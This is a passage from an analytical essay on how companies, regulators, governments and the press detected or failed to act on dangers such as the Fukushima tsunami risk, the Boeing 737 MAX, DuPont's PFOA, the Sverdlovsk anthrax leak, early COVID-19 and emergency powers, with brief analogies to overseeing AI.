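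A larger danger can also attract more scrutiny and spending. Journalists had more reason to pursue large frauds than small ones, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the US government spent heavily, perhaps too heavily, on airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But that spending came after the attacks had made the danger vivid.

The strongest evidence that elections and newspapers can prevent deaths on a catastrophic scale comes from famine. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed millions, and nothing comparable has happened in independent India. But Indian officials faced a danger that everyone recognized and that they already knew how to stop. The colonial government's Famine Codes, written in the 1880s, described the early signs of famine and required officials to open public works where hungry people could earn money for food. In 1943 the government lacked the will to use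 the codes. No such manual exists for a technology that has never caused a disaster, so a government under pressure from voters and reporters might still not know what to do.

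## Inquiries into disasters that companies and regulators failed to prevent

Healy and Malhotra's data cover votes and relief payments but not what any official knew about a particular levee. Inquiries and lawsuits can fill that gap, because they can compel a company to hand over its emails and compel its engineers to testify. Three cases left an unusually full record: the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and the chemical company DuPont's pollution of drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio.

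### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast sent a tsunami over the ten-metre-high ground where four of the Fukushima Daiichi power station's six reactors stood. Water flooded the electrical equipment, the cooling systems stopped, and three reactor cores melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), concluded in June 2012 that its employees had never imagined such an earthquake and tsunami and could not have done so.

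Evidence from later trials makes this hard to believe. Okuyama (2026) uses that evidence to trace the warnings inside the company in *TEPCO and its governance*. Two Japan Times articles from 2012, *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* and *TEPCO found wanting after knowing full well the tsunami danger*, describe earlier discussions with the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

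| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | A government earthquake research body said that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima | TEPCO kept using a method that assumed none would happen there |
| August 2006 | A study group of NISA and the power companies noted that a 14-metre tsunami could knock out Fukushima's power equipment | In October, NISA asked the companies to start considering measures |
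| Spring 2008 | A TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres | In July, a senior manager postponed a decision and asked for more research |
| Mid-2009 | TEPCO's tsunami engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan defences | The company did not set one up |

Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, postponed the decision in July 2008. He asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and until the society answered, TEPCO would keep assuming that a tsunami at the plant would be below six metres. Toshiaki Sakai, who ran the tsunami group, thought Muto was "buying time". One of Sakai's engineers testified that he "lost heart", and another that he had been fairly sure the research would confirm the need for defences. A senior manager who opposed the 15.7-metre figure later admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular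 scientific grounds.

The delay then made further delay easier. When Sakai raised the subject in 2009, a colleague asked how he could expect busy manufacturers to design equipment for a water level that had not been set. Sakai had to agree, because his group could not set the level until the outside study was finished. His engineers also had little access to decision-makers. They seem to have had only two chances to discuss tsunami risk with Muto, and Sakai encouraged them to take up smoking so that they could meet senior colleagues in the smoking room.

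TEPCO's engineers detected the danger and told their superiors, who could have acted but did not. The desire to save money explains this less than it seems to. By the end of 2010, according to Okuyama, TEPCO's engineers may have known that the chance of a tsunami higher than ten metres was slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year. If an accident would have cost shareholders ¥3 trillion, roughly the company's market value at the time, their expected loss was about ¥300 million a year. The Japan Atomic Power Company, in which TEPCO had invested, had waterproofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant in 2008 and 2009 for ¥33 million. If similar work at Fukushima had cost ten times as much and prevented nine accidents in ten, it would have paid for itself in about 15 months.

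A sea wall costing tens of billions of yen would have been a bad investment for shareholders on the same figures, but it might have been a good one for the public, because the Japanese government later estimated the total cost of the accident at more than ¥20 trillion. This is the gap between private and public loss that Shavell describes, but it doesn't explain why TEPCO neglected cheap waterproofing, which its staff had listed as an option in a document for a February 2008 meeting with the company's president. Okuyama blames a division of labour in which the tsunami experts knew about sea walls but not reactors, and the reactor engineers knew little about tsunamis.

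### TEPCO and its regulator

NISA knew much of what TEPCO knew. It took part in the 2006 study group, and according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, it heard in February 2009 about research on the Jogan tsunami, which had flooded the same coast in 869. NISA could have ordered TEPCO to build defences, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In 2012, the independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission, as quoted by Okuyama, said TEPCO had "a large influence on" the regulators while passing responsibility to them. A private inquiry the same year described the reverse relationship, in which the government set national nuclear policy and private companies carried it out, so a company could always answer that it had met the government's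 standards. The government and the companies could each treat the other as the guardrail. The government's own Investigation Committee, in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, also found problems in the preventive measures of both TEPCO and the regulator NISA.

One episode nearly meets the tests of capture drawn from Carpenter and Moss. In early 2011 the government's earthquake research body drafted a new assessment warning that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima. A NISA examiner had told TEPCO that the agency might issue instructions once the assessment appeared. At a private meeting on March 3, TEPCO asked ministry officials to change wording that could suggest repeated earthquakes like Jogan. A revised draft of March 8 added that there was too little data to tell. The public interest is easy to define here, because a warning should state what the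 scientists believe, and the text was changed in the company's favor within five days of its request. TEPCO maintains that it asked only for an accurate statement, and the data on ancient tsunamis were limited. The change came too late to affect the accident three days afterwards.

Nobody forced TEPCO to act before the tsunami. The story of its 2008 decision stayed out of public view for years, although prosecutors had pieced it together by 2013. The prosecutors declined to press charges, but a panel of ordinary citizens, which Japanese law allows to overrule them, then required a trial of three former executives. As a result, most of the engineers' testimony became public between 2017 and 2019.

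### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157.

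In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records.

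The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers. Since 2009, Boeing had selected and managed these employees itself. Boeing paid their salaries while they checked its designs for the government, a conflict much like that of the Gujarat auditors whom polluting plants hired and paid. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted" representation among the committee's five main themes, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

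Boeing had detected the danger long before the first crash. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The company did not report the pilot's result to the FAA.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal stabilizer (part of the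 tail) by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. That March its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed without understanding how powerful the system had become. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, which fits some episodes better than others. FAA managers had the relevant facts about the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and still sided with Boeing against their own specialists. With MCAS, however, Boeing withheld some of the facts, and even an independent agency can be deceived. Stricter separation between the FAA and Boeing would help against capture, but to guard against deception, a regulator needs its own test pilots and its own access to the data.

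Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall. But the House committee argued that two crashes in five months by a compliant aircraft proved the rules themselves were defective. Democratic majority staff wrote the House committee's report, which is a reason for caution about the word "capture", though less so about the emails and test results.

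### Why the 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew did not know how the previous one had dealt with the fault.

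After the crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to unwanted movement of the stabilizer, but its directive did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

The agency's reasoning had some basis. Its estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years, and only around 350 were then in service. If the crashes were spread evenly, the chance that one of the 350 would crash in the next five months was only about 1%. But the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, which the first crash had already made doubtful. The second crash came within about three months of the estimate. This could have happened even if the risk was only 1%, but it is much more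 likely that the estimate was far too low.

Foreign governments forced the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. China's regulator grounded it on March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the European Union and many other countries followed. On March 12 the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it reversed itself the next day. Other regulators had less to lose from embarrassing Boeing, and each could close its own airspace without American permission. Before the crashes, though, most of them had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so the agency's mistake had spread around the world.

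### DuPont's studies of PFOA

TEPCO and Boeing suffered huge losses from disasters that they could have prevented fairly cheaply. DuPont's case fits the argument about self-interest more closely, because pollution may have been a profitable gamble. The same company agreed in 1988 to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA hardly breaks down in the environment and stays in human blood for years. The journalist Nathaniel Rich described what the company learned in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016):

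- In 1961, DuPont's researchers found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In the 1970s, the company found high concentrations in its workers' blood.
- In 1981, the supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then checked seven births among its own workers and found eye defects in two of the babies.
- By 1984, it knew that PFOA had reached local drinking water.
- In 1991, its scientists set an internal limit of one part per billion for drinking water. One local supply contained about three times as much.

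Detection worked well here, but DuPont did not disclose these results to residents, and regulators learned of the danger mainly from what companies chose to report. PFOA had been in use long before the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let existing chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence of harm, and DuPont held most of that evidence.

A farmer and his lawyer exposed DuPont's handling of the chemical PFOA. Wilbur Tennant's cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill. Local lawyers would not take his case, but in 1998 he called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose grandmother had lived near Tennant and whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Three vets chosen by DuPont and three chosen by the EPA examined the herd and blamed poor husbandry. Bilott then found a reference to PFOA in a letter from DuPont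 to the EPA and asked the company for everything it had on the chemical. DuPont refused, and in 2000 a court ordered it to comply. Bilott spent months reading about 110,000 pages, and in 2001 he sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page letter.

The EPA brought a case over DuPont's failure to report, which the company settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, less than 2% of one year's profits from PFOA products. Bilott's class action on behalf of residents had more effect. DuPont agreed to pay for an independent panel of epidemiologists, approved by both sides, whose findings would bind both. Using blood samples and health records from about 69,000 people, the panel found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million. This was nearly two decades after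 Tennant's telephone call and more than three decades after DuPont found PFOA in the water.

### Whether polluting paid

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, 2017) uses documents from these lawsuits to examine whether DuPont had made a mistake. It focuses on 1984, when executives met to discuss reducing emissions. According to notes of the meeting, the company's lawyers and doctors were expected to favour eliminating the chemical altogether, but the executives decided to continue using it.

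In its simplest form, the calculation compares two costs. Let *C* be the cost of preventing the pollution, *L* the cost of being held liable and *p* the probability of being caught. A company that cares only about money pollutes when

*pL < C*, or equivalently *p < C/L*.

Both costs must be in the same year's money, which makes a large difference when punishment comes years later. At a discount rate of 8%, a $1 billion bill due in 30 years is worth about $100 million today.

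The affair eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales estimate that polluting was nevertheless worthwhile for the company in 1984 if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 19%. They also find that prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health, so the best choice for shareholders was bad for society. They argue that legal liability, regulation and reputational risk all failed to deter DuPont because they depended on information the company controlled.

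For comparison, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. At those odds, DuPont's gamble would have been a bad one. But fraud victims eventually notice that their money is gone, whereas someone with kidney cancer has no way of knowing that a chemical in the tap water caused it. Bilott got the case through a family connection, which also suggests that the chance of being caught was low. The calculation is limited because nobody knows what odds DuPont's executives had in mind, or whether they foresaw a bill on that scale. It does show that a well-run company could have chosen to pollute, which is more disturbing than incompetence because better management would not have prevented it.

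### What a collection of disasters leaves out

Inquiries examine disasters that happened, so they cannot measure how often companies and regulators prevent one. The FAA failed with the 737 MAX, but from early 2009 to early 2019, accidents on the scheduled US passenger airlines it oversaw killed only one passenger.

Inquiries can also make an ordinary practice look like a cause. Suppose there are 1,000 industrial plants and ten have a disaster. Investigators find that managers ignored an engineer's warning at nine of the ten, and conclude that ignored warnings lead to disasters. To test that conclusion, they would need to compare those ten plants with the 990 they did not visit. If managers had ignored a warning at 90% of those too, the finding would be no evidence that ignored warnings lead to disasters. If they had done so at 40%, or 396 plants, then 9 of the 405 plants with an ignored warning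 had a disaster (2.2%), against 1 of the other 595 (0.17%). The risk would then be about 13 times as high at plants where managers ignored a warning. But 98% of the managers who ignored one would have had no disaster, and so learned to worry less about the next warning.

Comparing Fukushima with nearby nuclear plants that survived the 2011 tsunami can help explain the disaster. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of similar height, but its builders had placed it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Tokai Daini also survived, though the waves there were much lower. Both plants had the same regulator and national policy as Fukushima, which suggests that choices made inside TEPCO contributed to the disaster and that Japan's nuclear system was not the only cause.

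In all three cases, somebody inside the company had measured the danger years in advance. This may make detection look easier than it is, because lawyers and investigators can only find memos that somebody wrote, and a company that never looks for a danger leaves none behind. Plaintiffs' choice of documents skews the record further, since a lawyer suing DuPont has no reason to publicize the occasions when its safety staff prevailed.

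### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for a bridge operator as a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who judged the decision beforehand, 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the expense. Of those told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, although the evidence about the risk was the same. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

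Fukushima is the case most exposed to this bias. TEPCO objected in 2012 that the 2006 study group had assumed a flood to examine its effects, without considering how likely one was. The 15.7-metre estimate rested on a disputed view of where earthquakes could occur, and TEPCO's managers were also dealing with the aftermath of a 2007 earthquake that had shut down another of its plants. Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in the criminal case that year.

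The best way to avoid hindsight bias is to judge people by what they wrote before the disaster. By 2008 TEPCO had a graph showing a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year that a tsunami would exceed the plant's design height, and some of its engineers knew that water above ground level would cut off the power needed for cooling. The company had meanwhile published estimates that the reactors' containment would fail only 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years, but these left out earthquakes and tsunamis. That omission would have been misleading even if no tsunami had come. The FAA likewise had its estimate of 15 crashes before the second 737 MAX crash. The judgement on DuPont depends least on hindsight, because the company set a safety limit for drinking water, found that a local supply exceeded it, and did not tell the people who drank the water.

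## How governments and media behave once a disaster has begun

The managers at TEPCO, Boeing and DuPont neglected dangers that the public could not yet see. Once a disaster has begun, the public can see it, and voters reward politicians for providing relief. If Pichai is right that people align when a danger becomes concrete, governments and journalists should perform best in an emergency, and sometimes they do. But an emergency also gives officials new reasons to behave badly. They may want to hide their part in causing it or fear how the public will react, and they can take powers that no parliament would grant them in normal times.

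### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people began to die of anthrax in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Medical teams disinfected kitchens, police shot stray dogs, and officials at checkpoints burned uninspected meat. At least 66 people died.

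American agencies suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk. Admitting a leak would have raised the question of whether the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Soviet and Russian officials kept blaming diseased meat or natural causes for ten years.

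The KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, with figures for 96 cases, most of them intestinal. Some of the American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how they reconstructed the outbreak without the confiscated records:

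1. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.
2. They asked survivors and relatives where each patient had spent the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
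3. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, April 2.
4. The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4. Airport weather records showed that, between the start of the classes and that first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2.
5. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km from the facility.

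Contaminated meat could not explain why the victims were located along the path the wind took on a single day. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, but could not establish what caused the release. A later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, reports that someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it.

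The false explanation probably misdirected some of the treatment. Doctors gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which made sense if families had shared bad meat. But the people at greatest risk were those downwind on April 2, including about 1,500 daytime workers at a ceramics factory. Among those who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure. If the facility's commanders knew of the leak, telling the city's doctors the next day might have allowed many of the victims to start antibiotics before they had symptoms. Officials at the facility later said they had known of no leak. Despite the secrecy, from mid-April the city vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 eligible people in the district where most victims lived.

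The army controlled the site and the KGB controlled the records, much as an AI company controls the logs of an incident involving its own systems. Outsiders could prove what had happened only because local pathologists had kept their notes and the government changed. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, when he was president of Russia, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Even then, the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted it.

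### The first weeks of COVID-19

Forty years later, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of an outbreak in Wuhan, China, within a day of the first official alert. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the sequence of events from published studies, interviews, internal WHO documents and government submissions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
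| December 30, 2019 | Wuhan's health commission alerts the city's hospitals to a pneumonia of unknown origin |
| December 31 | A Chinese business publication reports the alert, and the WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
| January 2, 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the entire genome of the virus |
| January 5 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| January 11 | A genome sequence from a Shanghai laboratory becomes public |
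| January 20 | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads from person to person |
| January 23 | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 830 reported cases |
| January 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency, its loudest alarm |
| March 11 | The WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

The panel praises Wuhan's doctors, who noticed the unusual cases and sent samples for testing. It also found that by the end of December there were signs that the virus was probably spreading between people, but Chinese experts took another three weeks to confirm this publicly. In early January, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

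The WHO, which was supposed to warn governments, was cautious for a different reason. Its member states had restricted it through the International Health Regulations, which they adopted in 2005. The regulations require confidentiality and step-by-step verification, discourage interference with travel and trade, and set conditions that the WHO's head must meet before declaring an emergency. The WHO told governments that spread between people was possible, but the panel argues that it could have advised them to assume such spread until evidence showed otherwise. When its emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, the members were split, although the panel believes the outbreak already met the criteria for an emergency.

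That disagreement caused a delay of about a week, and most governments then wasted far more time. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Many countries did not take concerted action until March, when the virus was already spreading at home or their hospitals were filling up. According to the panel, governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. A minister who closed schools in February would have imposed an immediate and visible burden, as one who pays for flood defences does.

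The panel admits that it had the benefit of hindsight. But on January 30 the emergency committee had advised governments in writing that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted social distancing.

The preparedness rankings that the panel examined did not predict how well countries coped. The United States had the highest overall score on one of them, the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of how well countries had prepared for epidemics. The panel says the rankings gave too little weight to political leadership and public trust.

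### Whether the public panics

Leaders may also delay a warning because they expect people to panic. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces this idea through disaster films back to *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which officials try to stop a deadly disease in New Orleans without telling the public.

Sociologists have studied how people behave in disasters since the late 1940s, when US agencies wanted to know how people would behave after a nuclear attack. By the 1960s, researchers had concluded that panic was not a problem in disasters, according to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006). Victims usually help one another, carry out many of the rescues themselves and commit fewer crimes than in normal times. Clarke, a sociologist who compared film scenes with real emergencies, notes that people may risk their lives to help others.

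Officials often mistake sensible behaviour for panic. After the Three Mile Island accident, many people outside the official danger zone also left, because they were cautious or did not trust what they had heard. Searching anxiously for information is not panic either. But most research on how people behave in disasters concerns floods, storms and similar events, so it cannot establish how they would behave if a new disease threatened to kill a tenth of them.

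In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess propose three relationships between panic and people in power. Elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic in others, or panic themselves. Their examples include the anthrax letters mailed in the US in 2001. Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", and examples alone cannot show how often officials panic. Still, officials could fail as guardrails in these ways without being motivated by greed or secrecy. An official who believes that crowds are about to riot may keep a warning from them, or send police to control people who need rescue.

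### Rumours after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on August 29, 2005, and flooded most of the city. Tierney and colleagues examined two weeks of coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. The papers described armed gangs, rapes and looters who "ran wild". Other reports described multiple murders and the rape of children in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter. Later investigation found the Superdome reports groundless. Captions on a widely circulated set of photographs described white people as "finding" supplies and black people as "looting" them.

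Within three days of the storm, Louisiana's governor and the city's mayor had ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead of focusing on rescue, though the governor had earlier put rescue first. Tierney and colleagues argue that the news stories and rumours influenced this decision, and that it reduced stranded people's chances of survival. They don't estimate how many died as a result. Soldiers later searched evacuees at the convention centre for weapons and drugs before letting them wait for buses.

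Newspapers helped protect Indians from famine by reporting local hunger, but after Hurricane Katrina, reporters could not reach much of New Orleans and often relied on officials. The police superintendent said that armed thugs had taken over the convention centre, and the city's head of homeland security spoke of gangs of armed men. Newspapers printed such claims, and their reports seemed to confirm what officials already believed. This was a common-cause failure, because the press and the government depended on the same rumours. The press did better at exposing the slow federal response. The director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency resigned under heavy criticism two weeks after the storm.

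Some looting certainly took place, and many residents took food, water and nappies because no help had come. Tierney and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say nobody had reliable data on the extent of the looting. They also acknowledge that large-scale looting followed Hurricane Hugo in 1989 on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, where the storm had disabled the government and conditions resembled those in New Orleans. But even if looting had been widespread, diverting police from rescuing drowning people to protecting shops would need a strong justification.

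### Speed and concentrated authority

A government facing a fast-moving danger may need to act before a parliament can debate every measure. If infections double every three days, a ten-day delay leads to about ten times as many. COVID-19 gives this argument some support. The Independent Panel compared 28 countries and found that responses were most effective where it was clear who could make decisions and where leaders heeded scientific advice. It lists China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam among the countries that tried to contain the virus aggressively, and most countries with that strategy coordinated it centrally. Governments in the parts of Asia that SARS had hit hardest in 2003 had already set up clear chains of command.

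The list includes both democracies and one-party states, so a fast response doesn't require a dictator. Successful governments also communicated openly and worked with community leaders. The countries with the worst results had uncoordinated policies. Some of their leaders dismissed the evidence, and more power would not have helped a leader who refused to act.

Concentrated authority can also help with some of the four tasks of a check and hinder others. China closed off Wuhan three days after its experts confirmed that the virus spread between people, faster than most democracies could have. But a doctor in a state that punishes unwelcome news has more reason to keep quiet, so concentrated authority can delay when leaders or the public learn the truth.

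### How often governments abuse emergency powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) report in *Emergencies* that nine in ten constitutions let a government take extra powers in an emergency. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive during an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

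That explanation accounts for lost freedoms more easily than for lost lives. People may have died because leaders neglected relief while pursuing their rivals, or because countries with powerful executives also tend to have weaker local government or worse hospitals. The correlation is still evidence against the assumption that extra powers save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that basic rights suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency.

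*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. This count probably understates abuse, because a ruler whose constitution allows almost anything can oppress people lawfully.

From March 2020, 59% of countries declared a national state of emergency over Covid-19, according to International IDEA's *Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Democracy Digest's *Covid-19 pandemic highlights democratic deficits (and resilience)* reports that by the end of that November, 43% of democracies and 90% of authoritarian regimes had imposed restrictions that International IDEA judged illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary.

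The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, judged democracies somewhat less harshly. Four months into the pandemic, its paper *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Maerz) reported that most had committed no or only minor violations of democratic standards. It found worrying developments in 89 countries, most of them already autocratic. According to a 2021 New Statesman article, 48% of countries enforced restrictions abusively and 35.4% set no clear time limit on them. In Kenya, for example, police enforced curfews with widespread brutality.

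Governments that violated democratic standards did not report fewer COVID-19 deaths than others. A government that silences journalists can also hide deaths, so the violators may have fared worse compared with other governments than the reported figures show.

### Why some emergency powers end

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that violations were most common early in the pandemic and then declined, though they remained high in the Middle East and North Africa and in the Asia-Pacific region. Most violations were therefore not permanent. But research cited by Lührmann (2020) found that leaders often keep emergency rules after the situation has improved. The economist Robert Higgs also described a "ratchet effect" in which government spending never returns to its pre-crisis level.

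No study cited here isolates what makes emergency powers end, but individual cases suggest that an expiry date matters most when someone independent decides whether to renew them. New Zealand's national emergency of March 2020 was set to expire every seven days unless the government extended it, and it ended after seven weeks. The leader of the opposition chaired a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers, and a court later ruled that the first nine days of the stay-at-home order lacked a proper legal basis.

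In Hungary, a law of March 2020 let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no fixed end date. Parliament could revoke his powers, but his coalition held two-thirds of the seats. Orbán gave up the powers that June, declared another emergency in November, and in 2022 replaced it with one based on the war in Ukraine. Parliamentary approval is a weak check if the same party controls both parliament and the government.

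Formal requirements can also fail because leaders ignore them. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because an extra requirement gives a government another rule to break. A government can end a state of emergency and still keep the powers it gained. France ended its state of emergency over terrorism in 2017, after two years, but first wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

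Some countries avoid the problem by giving governments fewer emergency powers. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy explains that Japan's 1947 constitution has no emergency clause because of earlier abuses, and that Ireland's emergency clause covers only war and armed rebellion. Both countries responded to COVID-19 under ordinary laws.

Expiry dates on emergency controls work best for dangers that visibly end, as a flood does when the water recedes. The threat of an engineered virus or a dangerous AI system could last for decades, and a government could always claim that lifting its controls would be reckless. Whoever decided whether to renew them would need to see the evidence for that claim, much of which the government would want to keep secret.

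## Dangers that institutions averted

Averted dangers rarely lead to inquiries as disasters do, but three are well documented: the sedative thalidomide in the United States, the thinning of the ozone layer, and asteroids. These cases were picked because they ended well, so they can't show how often institutions succeed, but they can help explain why these ones did. The role of self-interest also differed. Thalidomide's American distributor fought a regulator and lost, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals first opposed regulation and later supported it, and no industry stood to lose from a search for asteroids.

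### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a German drug for insomnia and morning sickness. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell regarded American approval as a formality. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier.

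A 1938 law required drug makers to submit evidence that their drugs were safe. But the FDA had only sixty days to object, and if it did nothing the drug went on sale automatically. Kelsey recalled in her memoir, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that this happened at least once. So a company had to prove its drug was safe only if an official insisted in time, which may be why The Independent says the FDA had to prove a drug unsafe. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all the country's new drugs, and Kelsey thought many of the medical reviewers were underpaid and sympathetic to the industry.

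Kelsey could reject an application as incomplete, and the sixty-day review period restarted when the company resubmitted it. At first she had no evidence that thalidomide was dangerous, but she didn't need any, because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* explains that her earlier work had also left her unusually well prepared. She had learned from wartime research on malaria drugs that a drug can affect a fetus differently from its mother, and from working for a medical journal which doctors repeatedly put their names to weak studies.

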